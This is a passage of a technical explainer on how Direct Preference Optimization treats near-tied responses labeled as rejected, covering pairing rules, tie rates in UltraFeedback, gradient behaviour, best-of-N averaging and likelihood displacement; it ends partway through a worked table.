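# What preference optimization learns when near-tied responses are labeled as rejected

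## How do scored responses become "chosen" and "rejected"?

Preference optimization is a stage in training large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It usually follows pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text, and supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which it learns to imitate good answers to questions and instructions. Each training example in preference optimization is a preference pair, which consists of a prompt and two responses, one labeled "chosen" and the other "rejected". Training shifts the model toward the chosen response relative to the rejected one.

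Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, point out that relative judgments of quality are often easier to collect than expert answers. Many developers now produce these comparisons automatically by having a judge score several responses to the same prompt, then labeling the best one chosen and one or more of the others rejected. The labels record which response scored higher but not by how much, so a response that fell just short of the best one can get the same label as a response that was wrong or useless. What the model learns from such a label depends on how the developer built the pairs and on the loss, the quantity that training tries to minimize.

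### From a prompt to a preference pair

The usual pipeline has five steps:

1. The developer picks a prompt, such as a question or an instruction.
2. One or more models write several responses to it. Models pick their words partly at random, so even a single model can supply several different responses.
3. A judge scores each response. The judge may be a person, a reward model (a model trained to output a number for how good a response is) or a general-purpose language model working from written criteria.
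4. A pairing rule turns the scores into preference pairs.
5. The model trains on the pairs.

UltraFeedback, a widely used open dataset, covers the first three steps on a large scale. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2024) collected 63,967 prompts from six public datasets. For each prompt, they drew four models at random from a pool of 17, which ranged from GPT-4 to small open models, and had each one write a response. This produced about 256,000 responses.

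GPT-4 was also the judge. It rated every response from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, viewing all four responses to a prompt together to keep the ratings consistent. In a separate pass, it critiqued each response on its own and gave it an overall score. UltraFeedback therefore has two sets of scores for the same responses, which mattered when other developers made pairs from them.

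Suppose a judge scores four responses to one prompt, A, B, C and D, at 8.6, 8.5, 8.4 and 3.0 out of 10, and is only accurate to within a few tenths of a point. A, B and C are good, and about equally so, while D is bad. A second round of scoring might well put A, B and C in a different order. The score gap is the difference between two responses' scores, and a pair is a near-tie when its score gap is zero or small compared with the judge's error. A and B are a near-tie because their gap is 0.1, while A and D are not because their gap is 5.6.

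### The loss that uses the pairs

Rafailov and colleagues introduced Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers train a reward model on preference pairs, then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. DPO trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model.

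The policy is the model being trained, and the reference model is a frozen copy used as a baseline for measuring how far the policy has moved. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) note in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* that the reference is typically the SFT model, which is also the policy's starting point.

DPO rests on an assumption about preferences that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The Bradley–Terry model supposes that each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a reward $r(x,y)$, a number for how good it is. The probability that a judge prefers one response to another then depends only on the difference between their rewards:

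$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $y_1 \succ y_2$ means the judge prefers the first response to the second, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 5 gives more than 99%.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, two responses with nearly equal rewards each win about half the time. If the scores in the example were rewards on this scale, judges would prefer A to B 52.5% of the time and A to D 99.6% of the time. The derivation of DPO assumes that labels are drawn at random according to the Bradley–Terry probabilities. A pipeline that always labels the response with the higher recorded score as chosen would instead pick A over B every time, just as it would pick A over D.

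To get from rewards to a loss for the language model, Rafailov and colleagues start from the goal of RLHF, which is to earn a high reward without moving too far from the reference model. A constant $\beta$ (beta) sets the price of moving away. The policy that best meets this goal has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

In words, the ideal policy $\pi^*$ takes the probability that the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ gives to each response and scales it up or down according to the reward. $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Turning the equation around gives the reward in terms of the two models:

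$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

$Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, which makes it very expensive even to estimate. But it depends only on the prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so it cancels. What remains is a quantity that a computer can work out from the probabilities that the two models assign to the two responses. This quantity is the implicit margin:

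$$m_\theta = \beta\,\big[\log \rho_\theta(y_w) - \log \rho_\theta(y_l)\big], \qquad \rho_\theta(y) = \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,/\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

The chosen response is $y_w$ (for "winner") and the rejected one is $y_l$ (for "loser"). The policy is $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for all the adjustable numbers inside the model. The ratio $\rho_\theta(y)$ compares the probability of a response under the policy with its probability under the reference model. The DPO loss is then

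$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l) \sim \mathcal{D}} \big[ \log \sigma(m_\theta) \big]$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset of preference pairs and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over it. The larger the implicit margin, the smaller the loss.

When training begins, the policy and the reference model are normally identical. Both ratios equal 1, so their logarithms and the implicit margin are zero, and the loss is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. Suppose training doubles the probability of the chosen response and halves that of the rejected one. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a common setting, the implicit margin rises to about 0.14 and the loss for that pair falls to about 0.63.

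This calculation does not use the judge's scores. Each example in the dataset contains a prompt, a winner and a loser, and DPO applies the same formula to A and B as to A and D. *Listwise Direct Preference Optimization with Multi-Dimensional Preference Mixing* (2025) describes the labels as a target that puts all the probability on the chosen response and none on the rejected one. Such a target does not record how strong the preference was or whether the two responses were equivalent.

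### Four pairing rules

In the original outline of DPO, the developer samples two responses per prompt and people say which they prefer, so there is only one possible pair. With four scored responses, the developer has to choose which pairs to use. The table applies four common rules to the example.

| Pairing rule | Pairs it makes (winner first) | Near-ties | What it discards, besides the score gaps |
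|---|---|---|---|
| Best against a random other | One of A–B, A–C or A–D | Two times in three | Two responses, picked by chance |
| Best against worst | A–D | None | B and C |
| Best against all others | A–B, A–C, A–D | Two of three | The order of B, C and D |
| All ordered pairs | A–B, A–C, A–D, B–C, B–D, C–D | Three of six | Nothing |

The first rule owes much of its popularity to Zephyr-7B, a small open chatbot. In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) "binarized" UltraFeedback to train the model, cutting the four responses per prompt to two. They kept the highest-scoring response as chosen and drew one of the other three at random as rejected. They considered rejecting the lowest-scoring response instead, but chose at random to "encourage diversity and make the DPO objective more challenging". The objective is harder partly because more of the pairs contain two responses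 with similar scores.

Other researchers have trained on the binarized version ever since. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (Afzali, Jeon and Brbić, 2026) uses it as one of its datasets, with 61,100 pairs for training and 2,000 for testing.

The choice of winner in that dataset depended heavily on how the responses were scored. Argilla, a company that makes data annotation tools, found that the Zephyr data took its scores from GPT-4's separate critiques. In hundreds of cases, the critique was scathing but the overall score was 10, the maximum, which Argilla reported as a bug. When Argilla rebuilt the pairs using the average of the four aspect ratings, the chosen response changed for about half of the prompts. The judge and the responses were the same in both versions, and Argilla had traced the bug to only about 2,000 examples, roughly 3% of the dataset,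 so the bug alone cannot explain the change. One natural explanation is that the top scores were often close, so a small change in the scoring method could change the winner.

Pairing the best response with the worst avoids most of this. *DCRM* (2025), which proposes a different way to select pairs, treats best against worst as the conventional method, and two technical reports from October 2026 use it. For LLM-jp-4, a Japanese open model, the developers sampled four responses per prompt from the SFT model and scored them with another language model, gpt-oss-120b. According to the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), they picked one response at random as chosen when several tied for the top score, and kept up to two as rejected when several tied for the bottom score. They also dropped any pair in which one response was more than 1.5 times as long as the other, to keep length from becoming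 a cue.

The same rule produced very wide gaps for the Swiss model Apertus. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports an average gap of 3.77 points on a five-point scale across 245,898 pairs, with 97.9% of pairs at least two points apart. Most chosen responses scored 4.9 or more, and nearly all rejected ones scored below 2. The gaps were wide partly because the models that wrote the responses varied greatly in ability. A developer who samples all four responses from one model, as LLM-jp-4's developers did, has less reason to expect such a spread.

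The drawback of the rule is that it discards the middle of the ranking. In the example, B and C never enter the training data, so the model gets no direct information about two responses that were nearly as good as the winner.

Top-versus-rest labeling pairs the best response with every other one, which brings back the omitted responses but labels them all as rejected. Argilla published a version of UltraFeedback built this way, which Hugging Face's *preference datasets for dpo*, a list of datasets on the company's website, describes as keeping every rejected response for each chosen one instead of a random one. In the example, A has three wins and no losses, while B, C and D each have no wins and one loss. The pairs therefore don't distinguish B, which scored within a tenth of a point of A, from D, which scored 3.0.

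Making all ordered pairs solves that problem. The developer compares every response with every other one and labels the higher scorer chosen, so $n$ responses give $n(n-1)/2$ pairs. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) describes the usual options for human labeling as one pair per prompt or all possible pairs. Cui and colleagues trained a reward model on 340,025 pairs from UltraFeedback, or about 5.3 of the six possible per prompt.

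The win–loss records for A, B, C and D are now 3–0, 2–1, 1–2 and 0–3. B is rejected once, against A, and chosen twice, against C and D. This is the only rule in the table that preserves the full ranking, but it loses the distances between scores. The records fall in even steps from A to D, although the drop in score from C to D is 54 times the drop from B to C. Half of the six pairs are near-ties, and in each of those the judge could easily have picked the other response. Experiments discussed later test whether this rule makes for better training than the others.

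A developer can also drop prompts on which the judge found no difference between responses. *BEACON* (2025), which proposes a method for deciding how many responses to sample, used a reward model to score 16 responses per prompt in its DPO experiments and dropped a prompt only if all 16 scores were identical. Reward models usually output many decimal places, so such a rule probably removes very few prompts.

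### How common ties are

Guo, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *TODO*, who propose a version of DPO with a third label for ties, found a clear case in the binarized UltraFeedback data. The prompt asks what activity Ninette de Valois was professionally involved in. Both responses answer that it was ballet, and both add that she was a dancer, a choreographer and the founder of the Royal Ballet. One of them also states a confidence of 95%. GPT-4 gave each response 8.5. The dataset labels the one with the confidence statement as chosen and the other as rejected. (An 8.5 cannot be an average of ratings from 1 to 5, which fits Argilla's finding that this version used the overall scores from the critiques.)

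Guo and colleagues also counted how often responses tie. In UltraFeedback, 17.0% of the roughly 383,000 possible pairs have identical scores, compared with 12.1% of pairs in the binarized version. One likely reason for the lower figure is that the chosen response always comes from the top of the ranking, which excludes ties between lower-ranked responses. In a set of conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on anonymous pairs of responses, voters called 29.4% of the comparisons a tie.

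The two UltraFeedback figures cover only exact ties, not close scores such as 8.5 and 8.4, so the share of near-ties is almost certainly higher.

How many ties a judge produces also depends on its scale. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a language model scored four responses per prompt, using only about 20 distinct values. Two responses to the same prompt got identical scores 67% of the time, and the top-scoring response shared its score with at least one other for 99% of prompts. When the judge compared two responses side by side and was allowed to answer "tie", it almost always picked a winner, so some of the tied scores came from the coarse scale rather than an inability to tell the responses apart. An exact tie in a dataset is therefore better evidence that the recorded scores cannot rank the pair than that the two responses are equally good.

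### Close scores, similar wording and disagreement

Two responses are nearly tied when their scores are close. They can be nearly tied without being "similar" or "ambiguous", though people sometimes use these terms interchangeably.

Two responses can have close scores and very different wording. Guo and colleagues show a pair from Chatbot Arena in which the prompt asks for the height of Mount Everest. One response is a single sentence with the height, and the other is a full paragraph that also covers the mountain's location, how it got its name and its popularity with climbers. The voter saw no obvious difference between them. Conversely, two solutions to an arithmetic problem may be identical except for the last digit, which is right in one and wrong in the other, and a competent judge will score them far apart. The Ninette de Valois pair is close in both score and wording, so it illustrates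 a near-tie well but doesn't show what near-ties look like in general.

Averaging scores across raters can make disagreement look like a tie. If one rater gives two responses 9 and 5, and a second rater gives them 5 and 9, both responses average 7 even though each rater had a clear favorite.

Common ways of combining votes have the same effect. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) counts a tie as half a vote for each side. Each response therefore gets 50% whether four raters all call a tie or split two against two. Similarly, a response gets 75% whether it wins three votes to one or receives two votes and two ties. The paper keeps this percentage as part of the label, whereas a standard DPO dataset would record only which response won.

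When a dataset keeps each rater's scores, one can separate pairs that every rater found close from pairs on which raters disagreed. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) does this for HelpSteer2, a dataset with human ratings. It treats a one-point difference between two responses as a slight preference and a difference of two or more as a significant one. After it excludes examples in which every rater saw a tie or had only a slight preference, raters still disagree about which response is better in 24% of all examples, so it is hard to attribute the disagreement to pairs that everyone found close.

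Few datasets allow this kind of check, as *Whose Gold?* (2026) found. One is MultiPref, which has 10,461 comparisons with four ratings each, two from crowdworkers and two from screened experts.

UltraFeedback has only GPT-4's scores, so measuring disagreement between raters requires ratings from outside the dataset. Cui and colleagues had three people compare 400 pairs, partly from UltraFeedback and partly from other test sets, with ties allowed. GPT-4 agreed with an individual rater 59.7% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random answers. The three people agreed with one another no more often, between 54.7% and 58.1% of the time.

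*Helpful or Safe?* tested the binarized labels by rescoring 500 random UltraFeedback pairs with other judges. Two general-purpose reward models agreed with the dataset's order 73.0% and 74.6% of the time, while a scorer trained on safety data agreed only 45.2% of the time. Random error on near-ties would tend to pull agreement down toward 50%, but not below it. The safety scorer probably applied a different standard, and some of the pairs it ordered differently may not have been near-ties.

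## What does the loss demand when two responses are almost equally good?

DPO changes the model in many small steps, and the gradient of the loss sets the direction and size of each one. The gradient measures how much the loss would change if each adjustable number in the model moved slightly, and training moves those numbers in the direction that lowers the loss. The gradient therefore shows what a "rejected" label does to a response such as B, which scored 8.5 against A's 8.6.

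### The push from a single pair

The loss for one pair is $-\log \sigma(m)$, where $m$ is the implicit margin. When $m$ rises slightly, the loss changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dm}\big[-\log \sigma(m)\big] = -\,\sigma(-m)$$

The reference model is frozen, so the implicit margin changes only when the policy's log probabilities for the two responses change. Multiplying the two rates of change together gives the gradient that Rafailov and colleagues derive:

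$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\,\beta\,\sigma(-m_\theta)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

Training moves against the gradient, so it pushes the log probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected response down, with equal force. The pair's weight, $\sigma(-m_\theta)$, is close to 1 when the policy strongly favors the rejected response relative to the reference model, and close to 0 when it strongly favors the chosen one. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version of the loss without this weight can make the language model degenerate.

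The implicit margin starts at zero for every pair, so A–B, A–C and A–D all begin with a gradient weight of exactly one half, although their score gaps are 0.1, 0.2 and 5.6.

The weights then diverge based on how well the policy has fitted each pair, not on the score gap. A pair's weight falls to 0.27 when its implicit margin reaches 1 and to 0.05 when the margin reaches 3. The policy may well fit A–D quickly, since bad responses tend to share faults and many other pairs also train the policy to avoid them. The differences between A and B may not recur in other pairs. If the implicit margin has reached 3 for A–D but only 0.1 for A–B, the near-tie has ten times the weight of the clear-cut pair. Weighting that concentrates training on the model's mistakes can therefore end up concentrating it on the least informative labels.

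The two pushes are equal only in log probability. When a response is already unlikely, a given change in its log probability is a smaller absolute change in its probability, so the loss becomes more sensitive to the rejected response's probability as that probability shrinks. *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO* (2024) concludes from an analysis of the gradient that DPO lowers the probability of rejected responses faster than it raises that of chosen ones. The paper leaves experiments to future work.

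### Why the push never stops

The weight $\sigma(-m)$ shrinks as the implicit margin $m$ grows but never reaches zero, so moving A and B further apart always lowers the loss. If a pair always has the same label, no finite margin minimizes its loss.

Mixed labels would change this. Suppose many judges compare A with B, and a share $p$ of them prefer A. The average loss and its slope are

$$-\,p \log \sigma(m) - (1-p)\log \sigma(-m), \qquad \text{slope} = \sigma(m) - p$$

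The slope is zero when $\sigma(m) = p$, so the margin stops changing at $m = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$. If the scores are Bradley–Terry rewards, judges prefer A to B 52.5% of the time, and the implicit margin should settle at 0.1. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the two log probability ratios then differ by 1, so A's probability relative to B's should be about 2.7 times what it was under the reference model.

If the label is always A, $p$ is 1 and the stopping point is infinite. Fitting the label to even 95% requires an implicit margin of about 2.9 and a log-ratio difference of nearly 30, which multiplies A's probability relative to B's by about six trillion. A real training run could make this change, because the probability of a long response is the product of hundreds of word probabilities. If A and B are each 300 words long, raising the probability of each word in A by about 5% and lowering that of each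 word in B by about 5% is enough. This is far too large a change for two responses that differ by only a tenth of a point.

Treating the higher scorer as the certain winner is a good approximation when the score gap is wide, but a very bad one for a near-tie. For the near-tie, the slope at the first step, where $m = 0$, is −0.025 with the mixed labels and −0.5 with the constant label, which is 20 times as steep. For A and D, where judges would prefer A 99.6% of the time, the two slopes are −0.496 and −0.5.

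These figures treat a judge's scores as Bradley–Terry rewards, which scores on a ten-point scale may not be. If judges actually preferred A 60% of the time, the log-ratio difference should be about 4, still far below 30.

### When the penalty for moving away stops working

The penalty weight $\beta$ is meant to keep the policy close to the reference model. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows that this protection can vanish when preferences are certain. If one response always beats another, the Bradley–Terry model can represent the preference only with an infinite difference in reward. No finite $\beta$ can offset that difference, so the best policy gives the losing response a probability of zero.

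Few real preferences are certain, but a small sample can make them look that way. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give the example of a response that people prefer 80% of the time. With only a few labels, it may win every recorded comparison, and the loss treats the preference as absolute. Datasets such as the binarized UltraFeedback have one label per pair, so every preference in them looks absolute, even those near 50%.

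Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues also ran small experiments with three possible responses and no prompt. In one, the data contained each pair once: the first response beat the second and third, and the second beat the third. After 18,000 training steps, DPO had moved essentially all the probability to the first response at every penalty strength they tried. A developer who makes all ordered pairs from three scored responses gets these same pairs. They preserve the full ranking, but the middle response, with one win and one loss, ended up with almost no probability.

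According to the same work, a less drastic failure is much more common in real data. DPO drives down the probability of any response that never wins, and when there are many possible responses but little data, some will appear only once or twice and never win. Top-versus-rest labeling always produces such responses, because every response except the best one has only losses.

RLHF suffers less from this problem. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that this is because its separate reward model fits the data imperfectly. The model's rewards stay finite even when fitting the labels exactly would require infinite ones, so the penalty still has an effect. DPO loses this accidental protection. Developers can limit the damage by stopping training early, but that doesn't change what the loss rewards. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed a different loss, IPO, which has a finite target and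 is discussed further below.

### Evidence that good responses lose probability

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-Augmented Data Enhances Direct Preference Alignment of LLMs*, apply this reasoning to an example with two responses that score 9 and 8 out of 10. If that pair is the whole dataset, the optimal policy always produces the response that scored 9, although the other is nearly as good. They call the drop in the probability of good rejected responses "unlearning". They trace this concern to NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 report, which proposed a loss that uses the score gap.

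In a second example, a response scored 9 is preferred to one scored 0, and a response scored 1 is preferred to the same 0. No pair compares the 9 with the 1, so the loss doesn't favor any particular split of probability between them. A poor response can therefore gain probability because it was chosen, just as a good one can lose probability because it was rejected.

To look for unlearning in a real model, Zhang and colleagues trained Alibaba's chat model Qwen2-7B-Instruct on UltraFeedback, then measured the log probability it assigned to rejected test-set responses that had scored 5 or more. Ordinary DPO lowered this log probability substantially. The model had not trained on these responses, so memorizing individual pairs cannot explain the drop.

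However, this measurement is a weak test of near-ties, because Zhang and colleagues do not break the result down by score gap. A rejected response that scored 5 may have lost to one that scored 9. DPO can also lower the probability of chosen responses, as the next section explains, so good rejected responses may have become less likely for reasons other than their labels.

Zhang and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.01, and for Qwen2 they used label smoothing of 0.3, which treats each label as if it had a 30% chance of being wrong. Smoothing gives the loss a finite optimum at an implicit margin of about 0.85, but with $\beta$ this small, reaching that margin requires a log-ratio difference of about 85. A target this large offers little protection, and it is the same for a near-tie as for any other pair.

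### Relabeling by target score

To fix this, Zhang and colleagues change the data and keep the loss the same. They add a target score to each prompt and turn every pair into two. In the 9-against-8 example, they set the target to 9 in one copy and label the response that scored 9 as chosen. In the other copy, they set the target to 8 and swap the labels. The model learns to produce either response depending on the target, which is set to 10 for users.

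When two responses tie exactly under this scheme, both copies of the pair have the same target score and opposite labels, so their gradients cancel at the start and the optimum is an implicit margin of zero. If the scores are 8.6 and 8.5, the two copies have almost identical prompts, but the label under each prompt is constant, so the loss for each copy has no finite optimum.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on five models, using benchmarks that included AlpacaEval 2.0. On AlpacaEval, a language model judges each answer against one from a baseline model. The table shows win rates corrected for the judge's preference for long answers.

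| Starting model | Before training | After DPO | After DPO with target scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 19.7% | 18.8% | 26.0% |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 20.9% | 21.5% | 31.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 24.8% | 28.7% | 31.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B-It | 49.2% | 50.7% | 59.3% |
| SPPO | 55.6% | 52.8% | 61.0% |

SPPO is a version of Gemma-2-9B-It that had already trained on UltraFeedback, so its results show what happens when a model trains on the same data again. Without the length correction, another round of ordinary DPO cut its win rate from 49.6% to 40.6%, while DPO with target scores raised it to 66.4%. Much of that difference comes from length. The average answer shrank from 1,822 to 1,544 characters with ordinary DPO and grew to 2,543 with target scores. After the length correction, ordinary DPO lowered the win rate by about 3 points and DPO with target scores raised it by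 about 5.

Qwen2's corrected win rate rose by 10 points while its answers stayed at about 1,790 characters, so length does not explain its gain. Doubling the dataset does not explain it either, because Qwen2 still reached 29.6% when Zhang and colleagues relabeled only half of the prompts, which kept the number of pairs at the original level. Asking for a score of 10 in the prompt accounts for some of the gain, since it also raised the ordinary DPO model's win rate from 21.5% to 24.4%. For every model, the two kinds of training differed by less than one point in average score on six academic benchmarks.

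When Zhang and colleagues removed the relabeled examples whose target was a high-scoring rejected response, Qwen2's win rate fell from 31.2% to 29.4%, still far above the 21.5% of ordinary DPO. Removing the examples whose target was a low-scoring rejected response instead left it at 31.8%. By this measure, protecting good rejected responses contributed about 2 of the 10 points gained over ordinary DPO, and most of the benefit came from training the model with the scores as input.

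A further experiment suggests that the answer depends on the judge. Zhang and colleagues sampled five responses per prompt from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and paired the best with the worst. With PairRM, a small reward model, as the judge, ordinary DPO reached a win rate of 41.8%. Adding target scores for the chosen responses alone raised this to 44.7%, and adding them for the rejected responses as well raised it to 48.2%. With ArmoRM, a much stronger judge, target scores for the chosen responses alone raised the win rate from 42.3% to 48.7%. Zhang and colleagues argue that a weak judge rejects good responses more often, so letting the model learn from rejected responses helps more.

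### Does it average out?

So far, B has appeared in one set of four responses and lost. There is a serious argument that this doesn't matter if the developer keeps sampling new responses from the policy. B lost because it happened to be sampled with A, and a response as good as B would win in most other sets.

Suppose a response scores higher than a share $u$ of the policy's samples for a prompt. If it is one of $N$ sampled responses, it is the best when the other $N-1$ all score lower, which happens with probability $u^{N-1}$. For a response at the 95th percentile and $N = 4$, that probability is about 86%.

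Under top-versus-rest labeling, the case is stronger than the 86% suggests. The winner of a draw is the chosen response in $N-1$ pairs, while each loser is the rejected response in only one. Since all pairs have the same weight at the start of training, the average net push on a response is proportional to its expected appearances as chosen minus those as rejected:

$$(N-1)\,u^{N-1} - \big(1 - u^{N-1}\big) = N u^{N-1} - 1$$

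With $N = 4$, this is 2.4 at the 95th percentile, zero at about the 63rd, and −0.5 at the median, so responses in roughly the top 37% gain more from wins than they lose from defeats.

The expression connects top-versus-rest labeling with best-of-$N$ sampling, which draws $N$ responses to each prompt and returns the best. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) gives each response's probability under this procedure as its ordinary probability multiplied by $N u^{N-1}$. The net push above is therefore positive for exactly the responses that best-of-$N$ sampling returns more often than the policy does. On fresh samples from the policy, the first DPO step points, on average, in the same direction as a step of supervised fine-tuning on the winners.

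Best-of-$N$ sampling is a good target to imitate. Gui and colleagues prove that its output beats an ordinary sample with probability $N/(N+1)$, or 80% for four samples. No policy at the same distance from the reference model can raise that win rate by more than one percentage point. The distance is modest. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, prove that the usual formula for the KL divergence (a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are) is an upper bound, which is 0.64 for four samples. With four samples, no response becomes more than four times as likely as it was under the reference model. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2025), in *BOND*, train a model to imitate best-of-$N$ sampling, an approach known as best-of-$N$ distillation.

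Labeling some good responses as rejected is therefore not a mistake in itself. Whether these rejections average out depends on when training stops, where the samples come from and what the scores measure.

### Where the averaging breaks down

The calculation above describes the start of training. Fresh samples change the balance between upward and downward pushes on B, but however many the developer draws, a consistent judge prefers A to B every time it compares them. Because that label never varies, the loss on the pair still has no finite optimum.

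Gui and colleagues calculate one possible finite end point, the average log-ratio difference between the best and worst responses in a draw of $N$ under a best-of-$N$ policy. This difference is $(N-1)\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{N-1}\right)$, or 5.5 for four samples. For the same four samples, the method gives 1 for the best response against the runner-up and 2.5 for the best against the third. The table compares these averages with the other two standards at $\beta = 0.1$.

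| Pair | Scores read as Bradley–Terry rewards | Average under a best-of-four policy | DPO label fitted to 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 1 | 1 | 29 |
| A–C | 2 | 2.5 | 29 |
| A–D | 56 | 5.5 | 29 |

DPO can move a model past the best-of-$N$ policy. Gui and colleagues had a small language model (Pythia-2.8B) write eight responses per prompt, then trained it on the best and the worst. Their own method aims at the best-of-$N$ policy. DPO and IPO settings that matched its win rate changed the model much more in other respects, and some nearly doubled its average response length.

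Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, derive an end point that is finite in some cases. Let $\pi_w$ be the distribution of chosen responses and $\pi_l$ that of rejected ones. If the two responses in each pair are independent draws, the policy that minimizes the DPO loss is

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

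This makes the averaging argument exact, since the result depends on how often a response is chosen relative to how often it is rejected. With four samples and top-versus-rest labeling, that ratio is about 18 for a response at the 95th percentile and 8 for one at the 90th. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the formula raises these ratios to the tenth power, so the better response's probability rises by a factor of about 3,000 relative to the other's, compared with 18% under a best-of-four policy. Real top-versus-rest pairs also violate the independence assumption, because the chosen response always outscores the rejected response it is paired with. With a consistent judge, this means there is no finite end point.

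A fixed dataset weakens the averaging further. UltraFeedback has only one set of four responses per prompt, so top-versus-rest labeling labels B as rejected in its only comparison. In Pan and colleagues' formula, B then has zero probability both as a chosen response and under the optimal policy.

Averaging can still happen across prompts, because responses that resemble B win elsewhere and the model generalizes from them. Even fresh sampling relies on this generalization, since a response of several hundred words will almost never appear twice. But the model can also lower the loss by memorizing which of two particular texts won. Other comparisons don't average out what it memorizes this way, and repeated passes over the same pairs give it more opportunity to memorize.

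The averaging also protects responses according to their rank, not their quality. When nearly everything the policy writes for a prompt is good, top-versus-rest labeling still pushes down the median response. Drawing more samples raises the rank a response needs to gain on balance, from about the 74th percentile when $N$ is 8 to about the 83rd when $N$ is 16. Gui and colleagues acknowledge that win rate is the wrong goal when scores have an absolute meaning, because a narrow win and a wide one should then count differently.

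The ranking among near-ties may consist mostly of judge error. If the error is random and independent across draws, it averages out. Equally good responses each win one draw in $N$ on average, so the net push on each is zero and the labels only make training noisier. But a reward model normally gives the same text the same score every time, so its errors repeat. If it adds half a point for a confident tone, the confident response wins every draw among responses of equal quality, and more samples teach the policy that preference more reliably.

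## Why can the chosen response lose probability too?

When two responses are nearly tied, training on the preference label lowers the probability of a rejected response that may be almost as good as the chosen one. DPO often lowers the probability of the chosen response as well. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this likelihood displacement, which it defines as a fall in the average log probability of the chosen responses while the preference loss decreases.

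The probabilities of all possible responses add up to one, so when both labeled responses lose probability, other responses gain it. Razin and colleagues call this displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

### The loss depends only on a difference

Suppose training doubles the probability of A and leaves B unchanged. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the implicit margin rises to 0.07. Suppose instead that training halves the probability of A and cuts that of B to a quarter of its original value. A has again doubled relative to B, so the implicit margin and the loss are the same as in the first case, even though A has become less likely.

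Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) state the general version in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*. Starting from any policy that minimizes the DPO loss, one can shrink the probabilities of all the dataset's responses to a given prompt by the same factor and spread the freed probability over responses outside the dataset in any way. The new policy also minimizes the loss.

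The chosen response may lose probability despite the penalty for moving away from the reference model, which was supposed to prevent this. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) explains why. The DPO loss follows from the goal of RLHF, but also from a weaker goal in which the penalty covers only the responses in the dataset, typically two per prompt. Under the weaker goal, the best policy gives each of those responses at most $1/e$, or about 37%, of its reference probability, provided that some response outside the dataset has at least as high a reward. DPO doesn't have to reach that policy, because the solution that Rafailov and colleagues intended minimizes the same loss. The solution that training approaches depends on how the model's parameters link different responses.

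### A worked example

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, the model turns the text so far into a list of numbers called the hidden embedding, $h$. Each token in its vocabulary also has a list of numbers, the unembedding $W_i$. The dot product of the two lists (multiply them entry by entry and add up the results) is the token's logit, $z_i$, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

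$$z_i = W_i \cdot h, \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose a model has only three tokens, No, Never and Yes. In the preference pair, No is chosen and Never is rejected. The first number in each token's unembedding measures how negative the answer is, with Yes at −1, No at 1 and Never at 2. For simplicity, training changes only the hidden embedding. The gradient then moves it in the direction $W_{\text{No}} - W_{\text{Never}}$, which is $(-1, 0)$.

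| | No (chosen) | Never (rejected) | Yes | DPO loss, $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unembedding | (1, 6) | (2, 6) | (−1, 0) | |
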